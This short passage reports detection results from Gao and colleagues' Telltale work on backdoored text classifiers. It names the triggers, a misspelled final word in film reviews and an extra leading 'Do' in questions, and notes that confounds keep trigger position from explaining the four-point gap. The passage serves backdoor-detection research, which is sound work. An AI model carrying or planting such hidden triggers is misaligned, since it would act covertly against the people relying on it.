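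Gao and colleagues tested two trigger positions in text. Telltale caught 99.4% of film reviews with a misspelled word at the end and 95.4% of questions with an extra "Do" at the start. The two tests also differed in trigger, dataset, network and poisoning rate, so they do not show that position caused the four-point gap.
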